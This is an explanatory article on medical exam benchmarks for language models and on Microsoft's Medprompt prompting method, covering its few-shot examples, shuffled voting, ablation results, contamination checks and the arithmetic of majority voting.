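# Medprompt and the limits of easy medical benchmarks: what prompting gains show and why harder cases are needed

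## Medical exam questions as a test of language models

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Researchers mostly test these models' medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions from the exams that doctors take. Thousands of these questions exist, a script can grade them, and human scores are available for comparison. In November 2023, a Microsoft group published Medprompt, a method of composing the model's input, or prompt, that raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 above 90% on the best known of these tests without retraining the model. Newer models exceed 90% with a plain prompt. Interpreting these results requires knowing what the tests contain and how the scores were produced.

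### The three benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a benchmark of freely accessible online questions from real and mock medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part follows the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and has 12,723 questions, split at random into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for the test. To stay within fair use, Jin, Pan and colleagues deleted one wrong choice from each question, leaving four, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Some questions ask for a single fact, while others describe a patient for a paragraph and then ask for the diagnosis, the treatment or the next examination. The best system of 2020, which used a search engine to find textbook passages and a reading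 model to choose an answer from them, scored 36.7%.

MedQA is an unofficial source of questions that approximate the USMLE, as Nori, King and colleagues (2023) note in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. For their main tests, they bought practice material from the National Board of Medical Examiners instead.

MedMCQA is much larger than MedQA, and its questions are shorter, averaging about 13 words against about 117. In *MedMCQA*, Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) assembled 193,155 four-choice questions in 21 subjects from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG, and from mock tests. They split the set by exam because exam boards reuse similar questions, and near-copies in the training set would inflate scores. The answers to the 6,150 AIIMS questions are not public, so in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose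 Tuning?*, which introduced Medprompt, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) scored models on the 4,183 NEET questions, as earlier studies had.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from the titles of research articles rather than from an exam. The task is to answer each question with yes, no or maybe, using the article's abstract with the conclusion removed. This tests the ability to read a study's results more than knowledge of clinical medicine. Two annotators labelled 1,000 items, of which 500 form the test set. A program that always answers yes scores 55.2%.

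| Benchmark | Source | Usual test questions | Choices | Human passing score | Human expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | US licensing-style exams | 1,273 | 4 | 60% | 87% |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams | 4,183, or a sample | 4 | 50% | 90% |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of research articles | 500 | yes / no / maybe | none | 78% |

*Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) compiles the human scores, which are less precise than they look. The 60% is the approximate share of correct answers needed to pass the real USMLE, applied to a question set that only resembles it. The 90% is the average mark of the top candidates in the Indian exams. The 78% is the score of one medical student, who read the abstracts without their conclusions and whose answers also helped determine the answer key. Jin, Dhingra and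 colleagues call it a lower bound on human performance, so a model that scores 80% on PubMedQA has beaten one careful student but might not beat a panel of doctors.

### One question and its score

An invented question in the MedQA style, shorter than most:

> A 24-year-old woman has had burning on urination and an urgent need to urinate for two days. She has no fever and no flank pain. Her urine contains white blood cells and nitrites. Which organism is the most likely cause?
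>
> (A) *Candida albicans*
> (B) *Escherichia coli*
> (C) *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*
> (D) *Staphylococcus saprophyticus*

The correct answer is B. Choice D is tempting because that organism also infects young women, but it does not produce nitrites. A script extracts the letter from the model's reply and awards one point if it matches the correct answer and none otherwise, regardless of the reasoning. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) also count refusals, truncated replies and unreadable outputs as wrong if they remain after retries.

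MedQA has 1,273 questions, so each is worth about 0.08 percentage points ("points" from here on). Small differences in score still mean little, because the questions are only a sample of what an exam could contain. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 93.3% to 95.8% for a score of 94.7%.

### How a prompt changes a score

The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps an instruction, but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt also includes a few other questions with their correct answers, placed before the question to be answered. A "5-shot" prompt has five such examples.

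Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A cue such as "Let's think step by step" can prompt it, as can worked examples that include reasoning.

A majority vote, also known as self-consistency or ensembling, means putting the same question to the model several times and taking the most frequent answer. The runs differ because the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. With *k* runs, the estimated probability of an answer *x* is simply its share of the runs:

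$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ answers } x]$$

If 100 runs on the question above gave B 58 times, D 37 times and A 5 times, the vote would be B, with an estimated probability of 0.58.

These prompting methods don't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. The weights define a function from a text to the probabilities of the next token, so a new prompt can change the answer while the weights stay the same. Worked examples make a reply in the right form more likely. Written reasoning becomes part of the input, so the final letter is then predicted from a text that already mentions the nitrites. Voting across several replies reduces the effect of chance in any one of them.

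Prompts also interact with model biases unrelated to medicine. Liévin and colleagues counted how often InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, chose each letter on the MedQA test when prompted to answer directly. It chose D 414 times, though D was correct only 265 times, and A 155 times, though A was correct 353 times. The bias toward D remained when they randomly reordered the choices, which suggests that it came from the position of the choices rather than their content.

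Prompting can change scores substantially. OpenAI's Codex scored 52.5% on MedQA with zero-shot questions and 56.6% with five worked examples. Adding chain of thought to the examples made little difference by itself (56.2%), but a vote over 100 such chains raised the score to 60.2%. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 43.4% zero-shot, 57.4% with five chain-of-thought examples, and 62.5% with a vote over 50 runs.

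The exact wording of the cue seems to matter much less. Liévin and colleagues tried 30 variants, including an empty cue, on 100 questions. Accuracy ranged from 31% to 48%, but the standard error at that sample size is about 5 points. On the full test set, five of the wordings scored between 45.1% and 47.1%, compared with 46.0% for the direct prompt.

### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People use the word "ceiling" for three different limits when they discuss benchmarks. One is the maximum score, 100%. When many models score close to it, the test can no longer distinguish between them, which statisticians call a ceiling effect.

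Benchmarks also have a noise ceiling, the highest score possible from correct answers when some answer keys are wrong or some questions have no answer. If 40 keys in a set of 1,000 are wrong, a doctor who answers every question correctly scores 96%, and a model that scores 98% must have matched some of the errors. A benchmark's real ceiling is hard to establish. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that twelve current models all missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions, drawn from the three benchmarks above and a newer one, MedBullets. From this, they estimated that the highest attainable score is about 3.5 points below 100%, though models can all miss a question because it is hard as well as because its key is wrong.

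The last is a property of the model and not of the test: the most that a model with fixed weights can do, under the best prompt, with the best tools and as much computation as helps. Work aimed at reaching it goes by the name of elicitation. If *A(M, p)* is the accuracy of model *M* under a set-up *p*, this limit is the maximum over all set-ups, and any single test result sits at or below it:

$$C(M) = \max_{p} A(M,p) \;\geq\; A(M,p_0)$$

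Evaluators want *C(M)* because a model's users will not stick to the evaluator's prompt. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, or whether a hospital needs a specially trained one, wants to know what people will get out of it after months of trying. Nobody can try every set-up, so a test gives only a lower bound on *C(M)*, and that bound can be loose. An evaluator who asked Codex only the direct question would have reported a score more than 7 points below the pass mark, although the same weights could reach 60.2% with a different set-up.

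The inequality concerns accuracy on the test. Treating it as a lower bound on medical ability requires a further inference. Random guessing alone would score about 25%, and a model that saw the questions in training may recall the answers. A prompt can also contain the answers. Nori, Lee and colleagues point out that a lookup table of benchmark questions would raise the score on those questions and on no others. Sampling error can also raise or lower a score, and Codex passed by only 0.2 points.

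### GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 in 2023

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Nori, King and colleagues tested it with deliberately simple prompts. They gave the model each question either alone or after five randomly chosen examples, and had it reply with a single token, which they steered towards the valid answer letters. They did not use chain-of-thought prompting or voting. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with no examples and 86.7% with five on the official self-assessment material, and 84.3% and 86.7% on the official sample exam. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored between 49% and 59%. GPT-4 was more than 20 points above the pass mark without medical fine-tuning (further training on medical material).

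About one question in seven in that study referred to a picture or graph, and this version of GPT-4 took in only text. It still got between 68% and 80% of those questions right, which bears on what such scores measure. The researchers followed up one of these questions, about a man with heartburn and a photograph of his oesophagus, and found that the history and the list of choices were enough to answer it.

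Google fine-tuned PaLM 2 on medical questions and answers to produce a specialist model, Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on MedQA. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) also describes an elaborate prompting procedure called ensemble refinement. The model first writes 11 separate explanations with answers. It then receives the question again with all 11 and writes 33 refined explanations with answers, one per call. A vote among these 33 decides the final answer. That makes 44 calls per question, or about 56,000 for the whole MedQA test set.

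Liévin and colleagues list GPT-4 at 86.1% on MedQA, which would put it five questions behind Med-PaLM 2. The Medprompt paper implies a lower starting score of about 81%, since it reports a 9-point gain to just above 90%. With either figure, the comparison could not show what Med-PaLM 2's medical fine-tuning had contributed, because the two systems differed in base model, training and prompting. It also left open how well GPT-4 would do with more than a rudimentary prompt, and Nori, Lee and colleagues built Medprompt to find out.

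### In what sense the questions are now easy

Medical exam questions are easy for current models, mainly on MedQA, one of the three benchmarks. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models with one identical prompt, and all of them passed MedQA, with scores from 67.5% to 94.7%. Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, scored 91.9%, higher than GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 did in 2023. All twelve models in the main comparison answered the same 668 of the 1,273 questions (52%) correctly, so those questions no longer help to distinguish between them. A month later, Freyer and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at a low reasoning setting, without examples, search or voting. It scored 96.86%, with 40 wrong answers in the whole set.

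With a plain prompt in 2023, GPT-4 had to give its answer letter immediately. In 2026, many newer models are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, so they already do part of what prompting used to add.

Scores on the other two benchmarks have changed less. The best MedMCQA score in the 2026 comparison was 83.8%, 6 points below the human expert figure. The best PubMedQA score was 81.6%, compared with 81.2% for GPT-4 in 2023.

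The questions are also easier because they list answer choices. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the choices and had another model judge the free-text answers, mean accuracy on MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop may be unfair to the models, since a question that ends in "which of the following" can have several sound answers without the list. But accuracy fell by at least 24 points for each of the twelve models, and the two with special medical training lost the most.

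## How Medprompt works and what its own tests found

Medprompt is a fixed procedure for building a prompt and combining the replies. For each exam question, it picks five similar questions from a training set and adds them to the prompt as worked examples, with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote in advance. It then asks the question five times, reordering the answer choices each time, and takes the most frequent answer. Nori, Lee and colleagues looked for techniques that were cheap to run and not tailored to their benchmarks. None of the steps is specific to medicine, and the medical content comes from the example questions.

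### Preparing the examples

The procedure needs a pool of questions with known answers. For MedQA, this is the training set of 10,178 questions. Each of them goes through three steps, once, before the test begins:

1. An embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, turns the question into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
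2. GPT-4 receives the question and its choices, writes out its reasoning, and finishes with a sentence that names its answer.
3. A script compares this answer with the key. If they match, it stores the question, the vector, the reasoning and the answer. If they differ, it discards the question.

The last step discards examples in which GPT-4's reasoning leads to a wrong answer, on the assumption that such reasoning is not worth imitating. Some bad examples remain, because faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer, and a pure guess does so one time in four. The filter also removes the questions that are hardest for GPT-4, so the remaining examples are easier on average than the test. If GPT-4 answers four out of five training questions correctly, the filter removes about 2,000 of the 10,178.

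Nori, Lee and colleagues twice describe GPT-4 as receiving the correct answer with the training question. But in their published algorithm, GPT-4 has to find the answer itself, and the filter makes sense only if it does.

Medprompt needs no medical fine-tuning, but it does need labelled exam questions. For each new question, its script searches a collection of 10,178 of them. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* reports that Google used the same questions to fine-tune Med-PaLM 2, which changed the model's weights.

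### Answering a new question

The same embedding model converts the test question *Q* into a vector. The script then computes the cosine distance between *Q* and every stored question *q*:

$$d(q,Q) = 1 - \frac{v_q \cdot v_Q}{\lVert v_q \rVert \, \lVert v_Q \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, so their distance is 0.04, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a distance of 1. Medprompt puts the five closest stored questions into the prompt with their reasoning and answers, followed by the test question.

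The script now makes five separate calls to GPT-4. Before each call *i*, it puts the answer choices in a random order. GPT-4 imitates the examples, so it writes reasoning first and then a letter, ℓ<sub>i</sub>. Since a letter stands for different choices in different runs, the votes have to go to the choices themselves. If π<sub>i</sub>(ℓ<sub>i</sub>) is the choice that carried the letter ℓ<sub>i</sub> in run *i*, the final answer is

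$$A_{\text{final}} = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}\left[\pi_i(\ell_i) = x\right]$$

Shuffling the answer choices prevents a bias toward one position from favouring the same choice in every run. It also makes the five chains of reasoning more varied than random sampling alone would, and voting helps more when the runs vary. The published algorithm has no rule for ties, although five votes can split 2–2–1.

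Medprompt makes five model calls per question, or 6,365 for the whole MedQA test, compared with about 56,000 for Google's ensemble refinement. Preparation adds at least one call for each training question, which brings the total to about 16,500, less than a third of Google's number. The resulting pool can be reused for any number of further questions.

### One question through five votes

The invented question from the previous section, about the 24-year-old woman with a urinary infection and nitrites in her urine, shows how the vote works. Suppose that the search has returned five training questions about infections of the urinary tract, and that the reasoning in one of them mentions that *Staphylococcus saprophyticus* does not produce nitrites. The five runs could then go as follows:

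| Run | Choice A | Choice B | Choice C | Choice D | Letter | Vote goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Candida* | *E. coli* | *Neisseria* | *Staphylococcus* | D | *Staphylococcus* |
| 2 | *Staphylococcus* | *Neisseria* | *E. coli* | *Candida* | C | *E. coli* |
| 3 | *E. coli* | *Candida* | *Staphylococcus* | *Neisseria* | A | *E. coli* |
| 4 | *Neisseria* | *Staphylococcus* | *Candida* | *E. coli* | D | *E. coli* |
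| 5 | *Candida* | *Neisseria* | *E. coli* | *Staphylococcus* | D | *Staphylococcus* |

*E. coli*, the correct answer, gets three votes to two. The letter D was chosen three times, so a script that counted letters and then looked up D in the original order would have returned *Staphylococcus*. In both wrong runs, *Staphylococcus* was the tempting choice and was listed last, as D. Without shuffling, it would have been D in all five runs, and a model with a slight preference for D would have leaned towards the same mistake every time.

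A single call with the answer choices in their original order would have given the wrong answer to this question. The vote gave the right one because the correct answer was still the most frequent across the calls. Whether that happens depends on how hard the question is for the model.

### What each component added on MedQA

To find out which parts mattered, Nori, Lee and colleagues added them one at a time and measured the score after each addition, which is a form of ablation study. Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* lists the scores up to 90.2%:

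| Set-up | Score on MedQA (%) | Gain in points | Questions gained, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 81.7 | | |
| Five random examples, answers only | 83.9 | 2.2 | 28 |
| The same with GPT-4's reasoning | 87.3 | 3.4 | 43 |
| Nearest examples instead of random ones | 88.4 | 1.1 | 14 |
| Vote over five shuffled runs (standard Medprompt) | 90.2 | 1.8 | 23 |
| 20 examples and 11 runs | 90.6 | 0.4 | 5 |

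The numbers in the paper's text are slightly different. Nori, Lee and colleagues credit the reasoning with 3.4 points and the examples and the shuffled vote with 2.2 points each, but the vote raised the score from 88.4% to 90.2%, which is only 1.8 points. They may have measured the vote's gain up to the larger configuration's score of 90.6%, which is exactly 2.2 points above 88.4%. In that case, part of the gain comes from using 20 examples instead of five.

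The gain credited to each component also depends on the order in which the components are added. Suppose that reasoning alone adds 1 point, voting alone adds 2, and both together add 5. If reasoning is added first, it gets credit for 1 point and voting for 4. If voting is added first, it gets credit for 2 points and reasoning for 3. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average the credit over all orders, which gives reasoning 2 points and voting 3. The study used only one of the 24 possible orders of its four components, chosen for simplicity, and its authors ask readers to treat the individual gains as approximations.

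An earlier experiment suggests that the interaction is real. In March 2023, Nori, King and colleagues asked GPT-4 to "think step by step" about the official sample exam, without worked examples, and then gave the reasoning back to it for a final answer. This did not improve its score. The 3.4-point gain in the table therefore seems to come from reasoning shown in examples, and just telling the model to reason might not have produced it. However, the two experiments also used different exams and different versions of GPT-4.

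Sampling error matters most for the smallest gains. A score of 88.4% on 1,273 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 points on either side. Comparing two set-ups on the same questions is more precise, but how much more depends on how many answers changed. The nearest-neighbour search added a net 14 correct answers, which is statistically significant only if no more than about 51 answers switched between right and wrong. For the 43 questions gained through reasoning, the limit is about 480, so that gain is much less likely to be due to chance. The evidence for the nearest-neighbour search is weak by comparison, and it comes from a single model. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, later tested three models on 36 clinical cases and found that nearest examples did not consistently beat random ones.

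#### Reasoning written by GPT-4 and by clinicians

Google's clinicians wrote the reasoning in the examples used to prompt its Med-PaLM models. Nori, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4 with this prompt and with one containing reasoning that GPT-4 had written. Both tests used five fixed examples and no voting. GPT-4 scored 83.8% on MedQA with the clinicians' reasoning and 86.9% with its own, a difference of about 40 questions.

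One example asks which muscle would help correct a marathon runner's rib problem, which is causing pain. The expert reasoning immediately identifies the pectoralis minor as the only listed muscle that originates from the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4's reasoning first gives a different muscle as the main one for breathing out, notes that it is not among the choices, and then explains why the pectoralis minor could help.

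Nori, Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4's reasoning may suit GPT-4's own strengths and weaknesses, or the experts' reasoning may contain assumptions that do not carry over to other questions. Length is a third possible explanation, because GPT-4's explanations were longer and more detailed, and a model that imitates them also writes more before it answers. The experiment did not hold length constant, so it cannot show whether the difference came from who wrote the reasoning or from how much they wrote.

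GPT-4 also did no better with the clinicians' examples than with five random examples without reasoning, which gave a score of 83.9%. This fits a smaller test in which Nori, King and colleagues compared expert-selected examples with random ones, both without reasoning. On MedQA, GPT-4 scored 82.3% with the experts' selection and 81.4% with random examples, but on MedMCQA and PubMedQA it scored slightly lower with the experts' selection. So having experts pick the examples, which is expensive, improved GPT-4's results very little.

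### The size of the improvement

The "9-point gain" for Medprompt is measured from 81.4%, the score that the first release of GPT-4 reached in March 2023 with five random examples. Medprompt ran on a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, according to the follow-up study *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024). That version scored 83.9% with five random examples, so about 2.5 points of the gain probably come from the newer model. Medprompt added the remaining 6.3 points over a simple few-shot prompt.

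The March study also explains why the starting scores in the previous section conflict. The 86.1% that Liévin and colleagues list for GPT-4 is the score of GPT-4-base, the model before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and avoid unsafe replies. With the same five-example prompt, the released model scored 4.7 points lower. Medprompt may have recovered some of this loss, so part of its gain may be ability that the base model already showed with a simpler prompt.

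Microsoft also expresses the result as a 27% reduction in error compared with Med-PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%, so it got 13.5% of the questions wrong, and GPT-4 with Medprompt got 9.8% wrong:

$$\frac{13.5 - 9.8}{13.5} \approx 0.27$$

In whole questions, the errors fell from 172 to 125. This compares two different models, so it is not a measure of what prompting does. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues write of a reduction of "nearly 50%", which matches the distance from the March score of 81.4%:

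$$\frac{18.6 - 9.8}{18.6} \approx 0.47$$

That figure includes the change of model. The reduction is 39% when measured from the newer model's score with five random examples, and 46% when measured from its zero-shot score. All of these percentages describe the same final score of 90.2% and differ only in their starting point.

The 90% threshold is arbitrary. A score of 90.2% is 1,148 correct answers, two more than the 1,146 needed to exceed 90%. The 95% confidence interval, about 88.6% to 91.8%, is entirely above Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%, but that score has a similar margin of error.

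### The other eight benchmarks

MedQA is one of nine multiple-choice sets in MultiMedQA, a suite that Google put together to test medical models. MedMCQA and PubMedQA belong to it too. The remaining six are subjects from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects from mathematics to law. The scores are in percent:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4, simple prompt | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | Lead over Med-PaLM 2, in questions |
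|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 500 | 75.2 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 1 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 79.1 | about 284 |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 86.4 | 88.7 | 95.8 | 19 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 6 |
| Anatomy | 135 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 89.6 | 7 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 93.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 0 |
| College biology | 144 | 95.1 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 3 |
| College medicine | 173 | 76.9 | 83.2 | 89.0 | 10 |

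Nori, Lee and colleagues present GPT-4 with Medprompt as the best performer on every benchmark, but on professional medicine it tied with Med-PaLM 2. Medprompt added four correct answers there to the 255 out of 272 that GPT-4 got with a simple prompt. On PubMedQA, it raised GPT-4's score by almost 7 points, but that put it only one question out of 500 ahead of Med-PaLM 2. The strongest result is on MedMCQA, where GPT-4 with a simple prompt scored practically the same as Med-PaLM 2. Medprompt raised that score by nearly 7 points, and the set is large enough to make the difference reliable.

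The comparison slightly disadvantages Medprompt in two ways. For Med-PaLM 2, Google tried several prompting methods and reported the best one for each benchmark, whereas Medprompt is a single method used on all of them. Nori, Lee and colleagues also label the GPT-4 baseline as five-shot, but the March results show that its entries for PubMedQA, college biology and college medicine are zero-shot scores, which were higher. The baseline uses the higher of the five-shot and zero-shot scores for every benchmark, so the gains from Medprompt are, if anything, slightly understated. However, Medprompt was run on a newer version of GPT-4, which favors it in the comparison.

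In late 2023, a general model with a good prompt matched or beat the leading model tuned for medicine on these benchmarks. This does not show that the medical training was wasted, because the two systems also had different base models. Nori, Lee and colleagues expect that fine-tuning and prompting could work well together. The results also do not establish how well the method works with other companies' models, because GPT-4 both wrote the examples' reasoning and answered the questions in every reported test of Medprompt.

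### The held-out check and contamination

Choosing a prompt by trial and error can go wrong in the same way as training. A team that tries many versions on one set of questions and keeps the best may end up with a prompt that suits those questions by chance. To guard against this, Nori, Lee and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each benchmark and did not look at it until they had fixed the method. GPT-4 with Medprompt averaged 90.6% on the questions they had worked with and 91.3% on the ones they had set aside, and it did better on the unseen part in six of the nine benchmarks. (This 90.6% is an average over the nine benchmarks and has nothing to do with the 90.6% on MedQA.)

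The 0.7-point difference in favour of the unseen questions is not meaningful. The averages match the published scores only if every benchmark counts equally, so medical genetics, with about 20 unseen questions, counts as much as MedMCQA, with more than 800. A single genetics question moves the unseen average by more than half a point. The check does rule out the large drop that a badly overfitted prompt would produce.

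Comparing the unseen fifth of each benchmark with the rest cannot rule out contamination, because both parts come from the same public source. If OpenAI's training data included MedQA, it probably included both parts, and the model would do equally well on each.

Nori, King and colleagues had looked for signs of memorisation in March with a method they call MELD. It gives the model the first half of a question and compares its continuation with the real second half. A match of at least 95% counts as nearly exact. GPT-4 could not reproduce even half of the text for any question in the official licensing material, but it reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a public reading test, with 99% overlap 17% of the time. A match is good evidence that the model has seen the text, but the lack of one proves little, because a model may have learned an answer without being able to reproduce the question,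 and nobody knows how many such cases MELD misses.

The official self-assessment questions were also behind a paywall, whereas the MedQA questions were freely available online, so the reassuring result for the self-assessment questions applies only partly to MedQA. Google's team criticised black-box tests of this kind as inconclusive and instead searched PaLM 2's training text for long passages from the benchmarks. Only OpenAI could run that search for GPT-4, since the training data is not public. Nori, Lee and colleagues list contamination among their study's open concerns. It would affect the absolute scores more than the ablation, because the same model answered the same questions at every step of the ablation. However, a better prompt might also help a model recall what it has memorised.

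### Exams outside medicine

Medprompt also raised scores in subjects outside medicine, which suggests that it doesn't work just by supplying medical knowledge. Nori, Lee and colleagues tested it without changes on eight more sets of exam questions. Six were MMLU subjects: electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology. The other two were practice questions for the American nursing licence, which are close to medicine. The average improvement over a zero-shot prompt was 7.3 points across the eight sets, compared with 7.1 points on the nine medical benchmarks.

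The two numbers are close enough to suggest that the method changes how GPT-4 approaches exam questions in general. Both also include the gain from showing GPT-4 any examples at all, which was 2.2 points on MedQA.

All seventeen sets have answer choices, and Medprompt depends on them. Five free-text diagnoses will rarely have identical wording, so there is nothing to count. Nori, Lee and colleagues suggest two ways around this. One is to embed all the replies and select the one closest to the others:

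$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a_i} \sum_{j} d(a_i, a_j)$$

The other is to show the model its own replies and let it pick the most likely one. The Medprompt paper tests neither option. It also warns that high scores on multiple-choice exams don't prove a model is useful in medical practice, and that a better prompt may reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to notice.

### Medprompt+ and the full MMLU

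Soon afterwards, Microsoft applied the method to all 57 MMLU subjects. According to *Steering at the Frontier*, GPT-4 scored 86.4% with five examples and 89.1% with standard Medprompt. Increasing the number of runs in the vote from five to 20 raised the score by less than half a point, to 89.56%.

The results were relatively poor in some subjects. *promptbase*, Microsoft's public collection of prompting scripts, describes the suspicion behind the next step: written reasoning may be a poor fit for simple factual questions, where the answer follows directly from the question. Medprompt+ therefore adds ten short few-shot prompts that request the answer without any reasoning. It also adds a screening call, in which GPT-4 judges whether the question needs a scratch pad. If GPT-4 says yes, the votes from the reasoning runs count double. If it says no, they count half. Leaving out one refinement,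 the score of an answer *x* is

$$S(x) = w\,R(x) + D(x), \qquad w = 2 \text{ or } \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where *R(x)* is the number of reasoning runs that chose *x* and *D(x)* the number of direct replies that did. Suppose that the 20 reasoning runs split 12 to 8 in favour of answer A over answer B, while the ten direct replies favour B by 8 to 2. If the question needs a scratch pad, A wins by 26 to 24. If it does not, B wins by 12 to 8. The omitted refinement is that Medprompt+ also takes into account how much probability GPT-4 gave to each answer, which OpenAI did not yet reveal to ordinary users at the time.

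The 20 reasoning runs, ten direct replies and one screening call make 31 calls per question. Together they scored 90.10%, about half a point more than the 20 reasoning runs alone. Microsoft announced this as the highest MMLU score so far, ahead of the 90.04% Google had reported for its new model, Gemini Ultra, with 32 chains of thought per question. The lead of 0.06 points, or six questions in ten thousand, cannot establish which system was better, because Microsoft had designed the extension after seeing where Medprompt fell short on this same benchmark, and neither description of Medprompt+ includes a held-out test.

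## Why voting helps on easy questions and why easy tests stop measuring

Medprompt's vote over five runs added 1.8 points on MedQA, and Microsoft gained less than half a point on MMLU by increasing the runs from five to 20. Basic probability explains why extra runs add so little and why a vote can lower a score.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose that a question has only two possible answers and that a model has the same chance *p* of getting it right on each of five independent runs. The vote is right when at least three runs are right. Three right runs can fall among the five in 10 ways, four in 5 ways and five in only one, so the chance that the vote is right is

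$$V(p) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

At *p* = 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68. The sum is 0.99 at *p* = 0.9, but only 0.32 at *p* = 0.4 and 0.06 at *p* = 0.2. Voting therefore raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on questions the model usually gets wrong.

Any real test mixes questions of both kinds. If 80% of the questions are easy for the model (*p* = 0.9) and 20% are hard (*p* = 0.2), a single run scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% on average, and a five-run vote scores 0.8 × 0.991 + 0.2 × 0.058 = 80.5%. If the proportions are reversed, a single run scores 34% and the vote scores 24.5%.

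Two further runs change the result of a vote over *K* runs (*K* odd) only if the first *K* votes split as evenly as possible and both new votes go to the losing side. The change in the chance of a correct result is therefore

$$\Delta = \binom{K}{M}\,[p(1-p)]^{M}\,(2p-1), \qquad M = \tfrac{K+1}{2}$$

This is positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. It shrinks in size as *K* grows, and does so faster the further *p* is from one half. In the example, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.16 for the hard ones, so the gains on easy questions shrink faster than the losses on hard ones. On the test with 80% easy questions, the score rises from 76.0% with one run to 79.8% with three and 80.5% with five, then falls slowly towards 80%.

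Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed this rise and fall in accuracy when they increased the number of GPT-3.5 calls from 2 to 1,000 per claim on AVERITEC, a set of 500 factual claims to label with one of four verdicts. One claim got the correct label in 67% of calls, so a large enough vote gets it right. Another got the correct label in 34% of calls and a particular wrong label in 56%, so a large vote gets it wrong. Chen and colleagues define a question as easy if an infinitely large vote answers it correctly, so by definition enough calls help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. They found empirically that existing tests contain enough of both for average accuracy to rise and then fall.

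### Four choices and shared mistakes

On a four-choice question, the most frequent answer wins even without a majority. The correct answer then only has to be more likely than each of the wrong ones, so a model can be right on fewer than half of its runs and still tend to win the vote. If the wrong answers spread evenly over the other three choices, any *p* above 0.25 is enough. If they all fall on one choice, the two-answer formula still holds. The table gives the chance that a five-run vote is right in both cases, with ties settled at random:

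| Chance of a right answer in one run | All wrong answers on one choice | Wrong answers spread evenly over three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.991 | 0.996 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.811 |
| 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.509 |
| 0.2 | 0.058 | 0.172 |

At *p* = 0.4, voting hurts if the wrong answers concentrate on one option and helps if they scatter. On the test with 80% hard questions, voting lowers the score by almost 10 points in the first case and by less than half a point in the second.

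In practice, wrong answers concentrate. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode can be switched off. Each model answered the 198 four-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, eight times. Two wrong answers to the same question matched with a probability of 0.61 to 0.65 without reasoning and 0.74 to 0.77 with it. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong choices, the probability would be 0.33. It would be 0.76 if 87% of the wrong answers went to one choice, which is close to the middle column of the table. Reasoning also made the models right more often, so a shared mistake could win the vote on fewer questions. On a set of mathematics problems, a vote over eight runs closed about a quarter of the gap to 100% for reasoning and non-reasoning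 models alike.

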